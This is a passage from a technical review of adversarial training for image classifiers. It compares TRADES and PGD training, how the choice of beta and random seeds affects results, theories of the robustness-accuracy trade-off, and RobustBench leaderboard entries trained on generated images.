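| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21 ± 0.67% | 52.33 ± 0.38% | 49.53 ± 0.05% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40 ± 0.30% | 53.12 ± 0.23% | 49.88 ± 0.16% |

Under AutoAttack, PGD training is 1.6 points more accurate than TRADES at β = 3, but 0.4 points less accurate at β = 6 and 0.8 points less accurate at β = 9. Under 20-step PGD, it is more accurate at every β. This test uses almost the same attack as PGD training, and PGD-trained networks lose more accuracy than TRADES networks when the attack changes. At β = 6, TRADES also has higher average clean accuracy, unlike in the earlier comparisons, but the results vary too much between seeds to be sure of this. Ye and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, although Rice and colleagues had urged researchers six years earlier to use validation sets.

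Newer methods improved on both losses in the same experiments. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) reached 82.62% clean accuracy and 51.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 1.2 points higher than that of the best TRADES setting, and its clean accuracy was also slightly higher.

ExGrad builds on AWP by combining three weight gradients in each update, computed from the clean images, the attacked images, and the attacked images with perturbed weights. It tries a small step along each gradient, measures how the margins on the attacked images change, and chooses the mixture that should improve them most. The coefficients add up to one but may be negative, and a setting called *R* limits how far they can differ from equal shares. At *R* = 0.8, ExGrad reached 83.75% clean accuracy and 51.25% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its gain over AWP in robustness is within the spread between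 seeds. The results differ more on two other datasets. ImageNet-100 is a sample of 100 ImageNet classes, tested at an epsilon of 4/255.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.69% | 24.42% | 75.86% | 44.81% |
| AWP | 53.96% | 25.78% | 73.02% | 43.21% |
| ExGrad, *R* = 0.8 | 57.80% | 27.53% | 73.53% | 45.36% |

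On ImageNet-100, AWP did worse than plain PGD training on both measures, so a ranking from CIFAR-10 may not hold on other datasets. Ye and colleagues ran TRADES only on CIFAR-10.

The gradient mixtures used by ExGrad are somewhat relevant to TRADES, which always adds the clean cross-entropy to its loss. In ExGrad, the coefficient of the clean gradient soon became negative in almost every minibatch. When Ye and colleagues fixed it at 0.1, clean accuracy was 84.91% and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 55.53%. At −0.2, clean accuracy fell to 81.17% and PGD accuracy rose to 57.40%. Following the gradients at the attacked images also lowers the clean loss, and at *R* = 0.8 the whole update still did so on average, so a negative coefficient does not mean that the network unlearns clean images.

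The size of an improvement can depend heavily on the test used. At a larger *R* of 1.2, ExGrad was 5.8 points ahead of PGD training under 20-step PGD but only 0.8 points ahead under AutoAttack. This casts doubt on another result from the same group. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start training with narrow layers and widen them as training proceeds. On an 18-layer network, GRAPE raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.70% to 56.94%, but they reported no AutoAttack results and did not compare it with TRADES. A stabilising term from earlier methods, including AWP, already brought the ordinary network to 56.05%, so growing the network accounts for less than a point of the gain.

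Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, reports that a smooth loss derived from consistency theory beat TRADES in both clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested, with results averaged over three runs. Changing β usually improves one accuracy at the expense of the other, so a gain in both is better evidence for a new loss than a gain in robustness alone.

Wang and colleagues, in *Robust Alignment*, instead changed the attack on selected images. They trained an 18-layer network with PGD and picked out the correctly classified images that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other images seriously reduced robustness. Their full method, which builds on this finding, improved on four standard baselines and 14 related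 methods in their tests. The finding may not hold for ordinary PGD training, because they left misclassified images unperturbed throughout, which alone greatly reduced robustness in the experiments behind MART.

### Seeds, tuning and the choice of beta

A controlled run can isolate the effect of the loss for one network, one dataset and one set of training settings. The number of seeds determines whether a difference of a few tenths of a point can be distinguished from random variation. If robust accuracy varies by 0.25 points between runs, as in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Three seeds are enough to detect a gap of 1 point but not a gap of 0.3 points.

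Recent fast-training methods differ by similar amounts. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) introduces a one-step method tested under the rules of *FastAT Benchmark*. Under one strong set of attacks on CIFAR-10, the method had 50.44 ± 0.16% accuracy, compared with 50.51 ± 0.16% for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging. Two older one-step methods, NuAT and LIET, had 50.11% and 49.93%. The figures for the rival methods come from the benchmark, not new runs. This guards against badly tuned baselines, but small differences in software or hardware could account for some of the gap.

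Badly tuned baselines are a common problem because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. For 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues measured 43.64% robust accuracy for PGD training in their non-zero-sum experiments, while Pang and colleagues measured 48.51%. The attacks were not identical, but the difference in accuracy is several times larger than the usual gap between the two losses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests an add-on module with both losses, and its TRADES baseline for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 has 46.98% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is about 1.5 points below what Pang and colleagues got from plain PGD training in 2020, so a module could add that much without exceeding the older result.

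The choice of β alone can decide the result, as the runs at β = 3 and β = 6 showed. Researchers often keep the value recommended for CIFAR-10, as Teymourian and colleagues did even on tissue images. PGD training has no β, but its training epsilon has a similar effect, and most comparisons set it to the test value. A fairer test would vary β for TRADES and the training epsilon for PGD, with the same number of trials for each, and compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

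## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

TRADES has a weight, β, to trade clean accuracy for robustness, which is useful only if a defender must give up some of one to gain the other. The results so far fit this assumption. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues list a 28-layer wide network with 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. This drop may be unavoidable, if no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the task. But it may also come from too little data or from the training method, in which case researchers could reduce it.

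### Tasks where the cost is unavoidable

Robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy in the striped task that Zhang and colleagues used to illustrate natural and boundary error, where the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, while one that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

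No classifier can have a robust error below 50% on this task. If ε = 0.1, a classifier that is right about the negative input 0.03 under every attack must answer "negative" everywhere up to 0.13, so it is wrong about 0.13, which is positive. Every input in a negative stripe can be paired in this way with one in the next positive stripe, and a classifier can be robustly right about at most one input in each pair. As β rises from zero towards infinity, the classifier that minimises the TRADES objective changes from the one that follows the stripes to the constant one.

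The conflict arises because a change of size ε can alter the correct answer, while the robust error still counts the original label as correct. The conflict disappears if the stripes are wide enough. With ε = 0.01 and ten stripes of width 0.1, an attacker can fool the stripe-following classifier only on inputs within 0.01 of one of the nine borders, so its robust error is 18%. Pairing inputs that are 0.02 apart shows that no classifier can do better, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

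In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which robustness and accuracy conflict because of the kinds of feature available. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other *d* features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η times the label.

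With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an l-infinity ε of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 on positive examples, and the reverse on negative ones. The sign of the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can move the reliable feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

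Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy. After the attack, a positive example whose reliable feature is correct looks exactly like an ordinary negative example whose reliable feature is wrong, so the classifier must treat the two alike. Such negatives make up 5% of all negatives, so a classifier that may be wrong 1% of the time can answer "positive" to at most a fifth of them. The same limit applies to the attacked positives, which gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

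More data can't remove this tradeoff, because it follows from the data distribution. But the tradeoff depends on the reliable feature sometimes being wrong. If that feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect clean and robust accuracy.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether real images contain useful features that an attacker can easily reverse. They chose a random class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it had good accuracy on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also help to classify real images.

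This supports half of Tsipras and colleagues' model, since weak but useful features exist and ordinary networks use them. It doesn't show that the robust features in images are insufficient on their own, which the theorem also requires. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but point out that networks might still lose accuracy when training stops them from using the weak features.

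### What varying beta shows

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST with ten values of β. They measured robust accuracy with PGD at an epsilon of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. The table shows six of the ten values.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
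| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy relatively little. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points. Over the whole range, the natural error roughly doubles, from 8.7% to 18.3%, while the boundary error falls by about half, from 64.8% to 31.1%.

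On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point while robust accuracy rises by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because MNIST is an easier task.

A sweep like this shows the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for one method, with one network, training set and schedule. It can't rule out a classifier with 91% clean and 51% robust accuracy. That would take an argument about every possible classifier, like the pairing of inputs in the striped task. Even with TRADES, raising β doesn't always lower clean accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that raising β from 1 to 3 on CIFAR-10 increased clean accuracy from 84.96% to 85.55% and robust accuracy from 43.66% to 46.63%.

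### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues, including Hongyang Zhang of TRADES, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset.

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Twice epsilon |
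|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

(These figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

Every distance between images of different classes is more than twice epsilon, the most an attacker can change any colour value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two such images differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, or 54 on the 0-to-255 scale. If an attacker moved both images towards each other by 8, they would still differ by at least 38.

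Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2*r* apart and epsilon is less than *r*. The classifier computes the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from any other. A perturbation of size epsilon changes each distance by at most epsilon, so the input's own class is still the closest.

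Computing these distances would require every possible image of each class, and a training set is only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution. The test is also easy to pass, because two images have to differ in only one of their 3,072 colour values.

A sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the test. With 10,000 weak features, any two examples almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of them, which is fifty times the attacker's limit of 0.06. Yet every highly accurate classifier on that task is fragile. Yang and colleagues object that this distribution isn't separated, because normal distributions are unbounded and so the two classes overlap. They are right about the distribution, but the overlap wouldn't be visible in a sample, and their own evidence about images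 comes from samples.

Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists, since people recognise images accurately and such small changes don't mislead them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts this but argues that a learning algorithm may be unable to find such a classifier from data. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem uses a family of tasks in which the sign of the first feature always gives the label, so a linear classifier can have perfect clean accuracy. An arbitrary rule on the remaining features also determines the label, and a robust classifier has to learn that rule if an attacker can flip the sign of the first feature. With 30 binary features, the rule covers about a billion combinations, and seeing the labels for some of them reveals nothing about the labels for the rest.

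Two other papers describe further obstacles. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) studies how large a network must be to represent a robust classifier on separated data. It cites a 2019 result by Preetum Nakkiran that a robust classifier can be exponentially more complex than an ordinary one. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) considers tasks where an input doesn't fully determine its label. This uncertainty limits certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which a classifier is provably correct throughout the perturbation ball.

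### Too little data

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the loss of accuracy appeared on new images. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. An ordinary network correctly classified 100% of clean training images and 93.81% of clean test images. The robust network therefore fit its training images about as well as the ordinary one, but generalised much worse.

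Adding dropout to TRADES improved both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43%, and accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 46.63% to 49.01%. The gains were larger on SVHN, where clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Some of the robustness gain may come only from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also prevents. The networks' very high robust accuracy on training images suggests that they had overfitted.

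Raghunathan and colleagues showed how limited data can create a trade-off between robustness and accuracy even when a perfect predictor exists. They studied linear regression without noise, where the model has more weights than training examples and learns the smallest weights that fit every example. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1), which miss the effect of the first input value.

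A second training input, (1, 1, 0), also has a correct target of 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1), because the method divides the effect equally between the first two values. This halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second. If the values are independent with mean zero, and the second has ten times the variance of the first, the test error rises from 1 to 2.75 times the first value's variance. So an extra correctly labelled example, like the perturbed images in adversarial training, can make predictions worse. The problem disappears when there are enough varied examples to determine all the weights.

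This explanation implies that the drop in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD training narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the opposite, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reducing it when they were plentiful.

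Both trends can occur in the same problem. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the accuracy gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. For perturbations large enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. The CIFAR-10 trend fits the small-perturbation case, but the gap there may still level off above zero.

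Raghunathan and colleagues also tested robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images to reduce the loss of accuracy. An ordinary classifier first labels these images, and adversarial training then uses them together with the original ones. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this never increases the clean error and makes the robust error equal to the clean error. The table shows their results for 28-layer wide networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD.

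| Training | 500,000 unlabelled images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra data reduce the drop in clean accuracy, relative to ordinary training on the same images, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Robust consistency training uses the unlabelled images only to penalise changes in output, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower than that of TRADES without those images. The labels that the ordinary classifier gives the unlabelled images therefore seem to matter for recovering clean accuracy.

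The linear theorem predicts no loss of accuracy, so the remaining 4.6 to 6.7 points need another explanation. Half a million images may be too few, some of the ordinary classifier's labels are wrong, and deep networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, using the worst of ten random choices for each image. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under these attacks rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised these figures further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

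### Identical outputs as the wrong target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual robust losses are too strict. A robust model needs to predict the same class throughout the ball, but these losses also push it towards the same probabilities. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for an image and 0.8 for a perturbed version of it. A model that outputs exactly these values has a KL divergence of 0.037 from the target at the perturbed image, because the target there is still 0.9. A model that outputs 0.9 for both has a divergence of zero, although it is wrong about the second. The model with the most accurate probabilities therefore does not minimise the robust loss.

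Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's output at each point with the true probabilities at the same point:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{*}(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *p*\* is the list of true class probabilities and *p*_θ is the model's output. The error is zero when they are equal everywhere, so the same model is optimal for clean and attacked inputs.

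Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so this error can't be used directly as a training loss. Pang and colleagues therefore replace the KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The new error then differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant, which is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each ball. Training can use the usual robust error, but pushing it below that constant makes the model too smooth, and the new error starts to rise. They suggest this may explain robust overfitting.

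In practice, they train with the squared difference between probabilities instead of the KL divergence. The table shows averages over five runs with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The squared-error versions also clip the loss at a threshold.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| PGD, squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES, KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
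| TRADES, squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |

For TRADES, clean accuracy rises by 2.3 points with no loss of robustness. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also becomes much more favourable with more data. When Pang and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide network with squared-error TRADES and a million images from a generative model, lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28% and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack only from 60.78% to 60.13%.

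These gains are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. The theory applies most directly to true distances, but these worked poorly, and with one of them, the l-1 distance, clean accuracy was at most 70%. Squared error might help for a different reason, such as limiting the influence of images the model gets badly wrong.

The argument also concerns the training loss more than the limits on accuracy. Pang and colleagues assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, which means their error counts the same mistakes as the usual one. The assumption fails on the striped task, so their result doesn't contradict the drop in accuracy there. They also accept that a trade-off can remain in practice when data are limited.

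### Recent attempts to reduce the cost

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues weaken the attack on images near the decision boundary. They also make two randomly altered copies of each image, attack both, and blend the results. The loss penalises any difference between the model's output for this blend and the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked copies. The table shows averages over three runs.

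| Training | CIFAR-10, 18 layers: clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, 28 layers: clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, 18 layers: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% / 46.74% | 87.49% / 50.96% | 56.56% / 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 85.35% / 51.88% | 55.39% / 24.51% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.69% / 47.94% | 87.54% / 51.76% | 58.53% / 25.65% |

The new method roughly matches or exceeds the clean accuracy of PGD training and roughly matches the robustness of TRADES. However, the baselines are weak. Pang and colleagues' 18-layer PGD network had 48.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the new method's 47.94%.

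Wang and colleagues also compared RPAT, a 2025 method, with a version of their own method that averages weights over training. On CIFAR-10, RPAT had 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their version had 82.76% and 51.65%. PGD training with weight averaging alone had 83.50% and 49.89%, so both methods were more robust than this baseline but had slightly lower clean accuracy.

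Another approach starts from an accurate network and changes as little of it as possible. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) update at most about 5% of the weights, choosing those with the largest gradients during one trial epoch of adversarial training. They apply this to a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with 96.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robustness.

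With TRADES, the sparse update raised clean accuracy from the 86.24% obtained by updating all the weights to 87.00%, and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.38% to 41.04%. With PGD training, it lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 82.55% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 41.16% to 41.61%. These changes mostly exchange a little of one kind of accuracy for a little of the other, and Wang, Ding and Wang say that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

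The loss of clean accuracy persists across many published models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, so that a better network design can't hide the loss. It finds a substantial loss for robustness to l-infinity attacks. But on CIFAR-10 with an l-2 limit of 0.5, some robust models match or exceed the ordinary reference model's clean accuracy.

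## Competitions, leaderboards and larger models

Competitions and leaderboards rank finished models, whose developers each chose their own network, training data and schedule. They include much larger models than most controlled experiments do. But because these choices are not held fixed, a high rank is weak evidence about which choice led to it.

### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules for a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The contest had one track for robust models, one for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class, and one for attacks that count any wrong class as a success. The organisers continually ran the submitted attacks against the submitted models. An attack could test only a limited number of images on each model and received only the predicted labels, not gradients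 or probabilities. Such an attack can start from an image the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong.

The competition did not fix epsilon. According to Zhang and colleagues, a defence's score depended on the smallest perturbation with which the top five untargeted attacks made it fail. Their TRADES entry came first out of about 2,000 submissions, and the perturbations that made it fail had a mean l-2 distance 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

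*Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted track, says more than 60 teams took part, so most of the 2,000 submissions must have been repeated attempts. It also reports that the organisers scored attacks by the median distance, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. For example, if one model fails at a distance of 1 on all five images, and another fails at 1 on four and at 1.57 on the fifth, their medians are equal but the second model's mean is 11.4% higher.

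The win does not show how much the TRADES loss itself contributed. Zhang and colleagues also used residual networks and expanded the dataset, Tiny ImageNet, from 100,000 training images to 550,000 through data augmentation. They report no entry that used the same network and images with the robust-optimisation loss. An attack with few tries also tends to stop at a larger perturbation than necessary, so the score partly reflects how hard it is to find the smallest perturbation that fools a model. In one respect the result is better evidence than the tests in the TRADES paper, because rival teams designed the attacks and had good reason to make them strong.

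### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, admits only models that generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the input, give deterministic outputs, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Its organisers say that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

The leaderboard tests each model with AutoAttack at a fixed epsilon. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, it uses the lower accuracy. MeanSparse, a modification for trained networks, removes small deviations of internal values from their mean. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that approximates the gradient through the added step reduced accuracy to 73.10%. The modified network therefore ranks second, behind the original. *VanillaBench*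 uses only the AutoAttack figures and calls the MeanSparse network the most robust.

The four published defences at the bottom of the table show why independent testing matters, since all have a robust accuracy below 1.5% and two had appeared at major conferences.

### The leading CIFAR-10 models

The table shows selected RobustBench entries at an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255, as of April 2026. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width relative to a basic design. The two oldest entries are the original TRADES and PGD-trained networks.

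| Rank | Network | Generated training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same, with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 6 | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 95.19% | 69.71% |
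| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 67 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES, 2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 79 | WideResNet-34-10 (PGD) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |

The list had 98 robust models in April, and *VanillaBench* counted the same number in July 2026, none newer than 2024. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to methods from the past two years.

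RobustBench has no column for the training loss, but the fifth and tenth entries use TRADES, and the ninth uses the variant by Cui and colleagues that splits the KL divergence into two parts and reweights one of them. The sixth entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one, which explains why its clean accuracy is the highest in the table.

### Training on generated images

The fifth and tenth entries come from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They generated new images with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The model generates each image for a chosen class, which serves as the image's label. To get one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

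With one million generated images, an epoch still has 50,000 examples, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so the network trains on each image less often. The loss is TRADES with β = 5, and the final model uses a running average of the weights.

The next table shows how the number of generated images affects a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD accuracy on validation data.

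| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust overfitting lowers accuracy under attack by nine points by the end of training, so stopping early is essential. With half a million or more generated images, the last checkpoint is as good as the best one, and longer training helps. With 20 million generated images and larger minibatches, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

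Image quality also matters. The classifier reached 57.78% robust accuracy when the generator took only 5 refinement steps per image, compared with 63.35% for 20 steps, though even the 5-step images were better than none. An earlier project had trained the same kind of network for 800 epochs on a million images from an older diffusion model and reached 60.73%. With the newer generator and the same number of images, epochs and examples per minibatch, Wang and colleagues reached 63.96%, and clean accuracy rose from 87.33% to 91.43%. The two training recipes differed slightly, so the generator may not account for the whole gain.

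The choice of β matters less when images are plentiful. With one million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy only from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising it further to 8 lowered both accuracies. Five runs at β = 5 had a standard deviation of 0.12 points in robust accuracy, so the one-point gain is probably real, but it is small compared with the nine points gained from the images.

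A generator can also bring in information from outside the classifier's dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, a classifier trained with images from a generator that had seen only that dataset reached 23.40% robust accuracy. Another reached 31.30% with a generator trained on the full ImageNet, the source of Tiny ImageNet's images, though generated images also made up a larger share of its training examples (80% instead of 60%).

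### Scaling and its limits

The first and third CIFAR-10 entries are from a 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. The formulas showed that earlier record holders had used computation inefficiently. The third entry fits this finding, since its WideResNet-82-8 has only about 30% as many weights as a WideResNet-70-16 (the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width). But it is 0.9 points more robust than the fifth entry, having trained on six times as many generated images.

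The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class.

If people correctly classify every attacked image that the network does, this means that they would also fail on roughly 10 of the 26 images in every hundred that the network misclassifies. On those images, the network's "error" may be a reasonable answer. The estimate comes from a small experiment, and the attacks targeted the network instead of the people. But it weakens the argument that human vision proves that a perfectly robust CIFAR-10 classifier is possible at 8/255. It also casts doubt on the usual assumption that the correct label is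 the same throughout the perturbation ball.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer a different kind of evidence that model size matters for robustness. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 robust models, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for an 18-layer residual network and 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. Most of the images that the smaller networks always got wrong are therefore learnable in principle.

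With the WideResNet-34-10, TRADES models agreed with one another more often than PGD-trained models did, both when they were right and when they were wrong. All ten PGD-trained models got the same 2,608 images wrong and the same 21,277 right. For TRADES, the figures were 4,511 and 32,727.

### How much of the progress came from the loss

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20.6 points between the TRADES network of 2019 and the current leader. Figures from RobustBench and from Wang and colleagues trace 17.6 of these points through networks that all use TRADES.

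| Step | AutoAttack accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES network, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 with newer settings, including weight averaging | 54.37% | 1.3 |
| Add 1 million generated images | 63.35% | 9.0 |
| Use 50 million instead | 64.53% | 1.2 |
| Train for 1,600 epochs with larger minibatches | 67.17% | 2.6 |
| Use a WideResNet-70-16 and 2,000 epochs | 70.69% | 3.5 |

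How much of the rise is credited to each change depends on the order of the steps, because a larger network can make better use of more images. Several steps also change more than one thing, which makes the effect of averaging hard to isolate, but Gowal and colleagues measured a gain of 1.4 points from it in a controlled test of PGD training. More and better data still account for over half of the rise. The loss accounts for none of it, since only β changed, from 6 to 5.

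The ninth and tenth entries, both WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with 20 million generated images, roughly show how much a better loss helps at this scale. The network by Cui and colleagues is 0.4 points more robust than the TRADES one and 0.3 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, networks of this size from the same two groups also differ by 0.4 points in robustness, but the one trained with the newer loss is 1.3 points more accurate on clean images. These gains are larger than the variation between seeds that Wang and colleagues measured, but the two groups may have trained their models differently in other ways.

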